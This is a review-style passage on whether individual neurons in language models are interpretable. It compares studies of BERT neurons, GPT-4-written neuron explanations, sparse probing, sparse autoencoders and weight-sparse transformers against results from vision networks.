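In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated the same neuron in different datasets. BERT is a transformer from 2018 that produces general representations of text. For its neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

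Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four sources of text, partly because each source occupied its own region of the activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other anyway. The top sentences from one source can therefore share a pattern that has little to do with the neuron.

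Neurons did only as well as random directions in this study, which resembles the result that Szegedy and colleagues reported for images in 2013. This is weak evidence about MLP neurons, because the "neurons" here were coordinates of BERT's final residual stream, where there is no strong reason to expect the axes to be special. The warning about relying on one source of text applies to any kind of neuron.

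### GPT-4 as the annotator

People cannot label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4. They gave it texts marked with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

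The method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the method worked worse on larger models. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that explanations for neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average, while a search for better-explained directions in the same layer raised the average to 0.718.

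A neuron can score low without being polysemantic. It might detect one thing that people have no word for, or GPT-4 might have missed the pattern, since its explanations were worse than human-written ones.

Explanations with high scores can also be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons with scores of 0.8 or more, out of roughly 1,700 by their count. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing examples of the explained concept and separately collected sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the examples of their concepts, and only 50 percent of what activated them fitted the explanations. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

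The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts, five of them top examples and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts mentions it is about one in 2,000. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong in about half of the cases it covers.

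The new test was also strict because it counted every activation above zero. Labels for vision neurons fit much worse too when La Rosa and colleagues included weak activations.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as their explanations suggest. For a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a year neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. The information may have been spread across too many neurons for this test to detect it. A linear classifier using 16 neurons with similar explanations scored 0.73 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and one using 16 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.69.

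### Shared neurons for phrases, separate neurons for contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from features instead of neurons. They chose more than 100 properties of text and trained classifiers to detect each one using only a few neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

Researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that seemed almost perfect. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, and one responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at that neuron's strongest examples would have hidden this variety, because in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were the same fragment of German words.

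The model can still identify a phrase by combining neurons. Suppose that "social security" activates each of three neurons by 5, while other phrases activate only one of them, by at most 8. No single neuron can identify the phrase, but the sum is 15 for "social security" and at most 8 for anything else. When Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three real neurons, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed.

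Two-word phrases suit superposition unusually well. There are far more of them than neurons, and only one can end at each token, so they never interfere by occurring together. The first quarter of the MLP layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as the toy models of superposition predict. But the study examined 21 phrases and did not show that a layer can recover more phrases than it has neurons.

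Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be monosemantic, each responding to one context, such as French text or Go code. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by 8 percent and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2 percent.

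Gurnee and colleagues warn that they could not prove any of these neurons monosemantic, because a random sample of text may not include a rare second trigger. When they tested one neuron against random text, it was an excellent detector of the titles of scientific papers. But more than half of its activations came from section titles, which are rare in a random sample.

Polysemantic neurons become less common with depth in language models, the reverse of the pattern in InceptionV1. The theory of superposition is consistent with both patterns, because a language model's early layers seem to combine tokens into a huge number of rare phrases, whereas the edges that an image classifier detects first are common.

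### Ratings across a neuron's whole range

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 directions on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. To compare the directions with the neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 neurons and directions without knowing which were which. The examples came from 11 ranges of activation so that weak responses counted too.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median range of a learned direction scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. A language model given an explanation of a unit also predicted which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for directions and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

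One direction responded to Arabic script, and the researchers found no neuron that matched it. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, so the comparison covers most of what the layer does.

This is the worst result for language-model neurons, but it comes from one rater and a very small model. The model has only 512 neurons for processing all kinds of text, so unrelated features may be unusually likely to share a neuron.

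### Is this worse than in vision?

The answer depends heavily on which examples people judge.

| Network | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | Most active image patches | 76% of 256 neurons had a valid description |
| ResNet-18 (images) | Strongest 0.5% of activations | 31% of 128 neurons were polysemantic |
| ResNet-18 (images) | All activations above zero | About 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic |
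| 16-layer transformer (text) | 25 strongest examples | All 160 neurons had a pattern, with 3.6 on average |
| One-layer transformer (text) | Examples from the whole range | The median neuron had no recognizable meaning |

In both vision and language models, neurons look interpretable at their highest activations but much less so across their full activation range. Someone could make either kind of model look worse by choosing which results to compare.

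The correlations are also inconclusive. The average of 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL is close to the 0.19 that Oikarinen and colleagues found for the best method of labelling vision neurons. But half of the excerpts used to calculate the GPT-2 score were top examples, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and crowd workers' mistakes probably lowered the vision score.

De Varda and colleagues found that axes match better between separately trained vision networks than between separately trained language models. But the language-model axes they compared came from the residual stream, so the result does not show that MLP neurons are less meaningful than vision neurons.

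Language models are clearly harder to explain in one practical respect, their size. InceptionV1 has about 7,000 neurons, while the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 524,000.

### The case for keeping neurons

Recent surveys tend to treat the study of single neurons as an earlier stage of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes superposition as a major obstacle to neuron-level analysis and presents sparse autoencoders as a way around it. Early work on autoencoders was more cautious about what causes polysemanticity, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls superposition one hypothesized cause.

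Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned how much the autoencoders improve on neurons. They ran the same tests on both. In one, a language model summarizes the texts that activate a unit and then predicts which new texts will activate it. A perfect score is 1.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
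| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, keeping the ten most active | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The gap between neurons and learned directions is easier to see when both are compared with an untrained network. In Gemma, the neurons scored only 0.03 above that baseline, while the autoencoder's learned directions scored 0.10 above it. When only the ten most active neurons for each token were kept, they were nearly as interpretable as the learned directions, but they explained only 16 percent of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70 percent for the autoencoder.

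One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder directions from Gemma by the ten texts that activated each most strongly, without knowing which were neurons and which were directions. This person could interpret 14 of the neurons and 15 of the directions. The neurons' 28 percent is far below AlexNet's 76 percent, but the learned directions did hardly better, so it is unlikely that the mixing of features in neurons fully explains the gap. The result also differs sharply from that of Bricken and colleagues, who used a much smaller model, trained their autoencoder on the neurons rather than on the layer's output, and included weak activations.

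Other researchers keep the neurons but interpret them in groups. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factorized a layer's activations on many tokens, much as researchers had done with InceptionV1. This produces groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The weights within a group can be negative here, and the method sets all but the largest to zero.

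The groups detected concepts about as well as the directions of public sparse autoencoders, and they were better at steering the model's text towards a concept while keeping it fluent. Groups for different days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day had a few more of its own. A core neuron does not represent any single day, but its role is clear once one knows which groups it belongs to. The researchers used only 100 to 400 groups, so these results do not require more features than neurons.

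*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a similar case for circuits, as its title states.

A further possibility is to train models whose parts are easier to read. Bricken and colleagues had tried to do this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, down to a single one. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. A small example shows why. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together and each call for a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is

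¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Image classifiers usually minimize the same kind of loss, so a similar pressure could exist in them.

Limiting the connections has worked better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training forced most of the weights to zero, so each part of the model connected to few others. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits that performed them were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing one of these circuits and leaving the rest of the model intact made performance on its task collapse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be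 explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

These models were built to be readable, so they do not show that neurons in existing models are readable. The 2025 study does link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. It trains the sparse model together with linear maps that translate activations between the two in both directions, so that their layers can work together.
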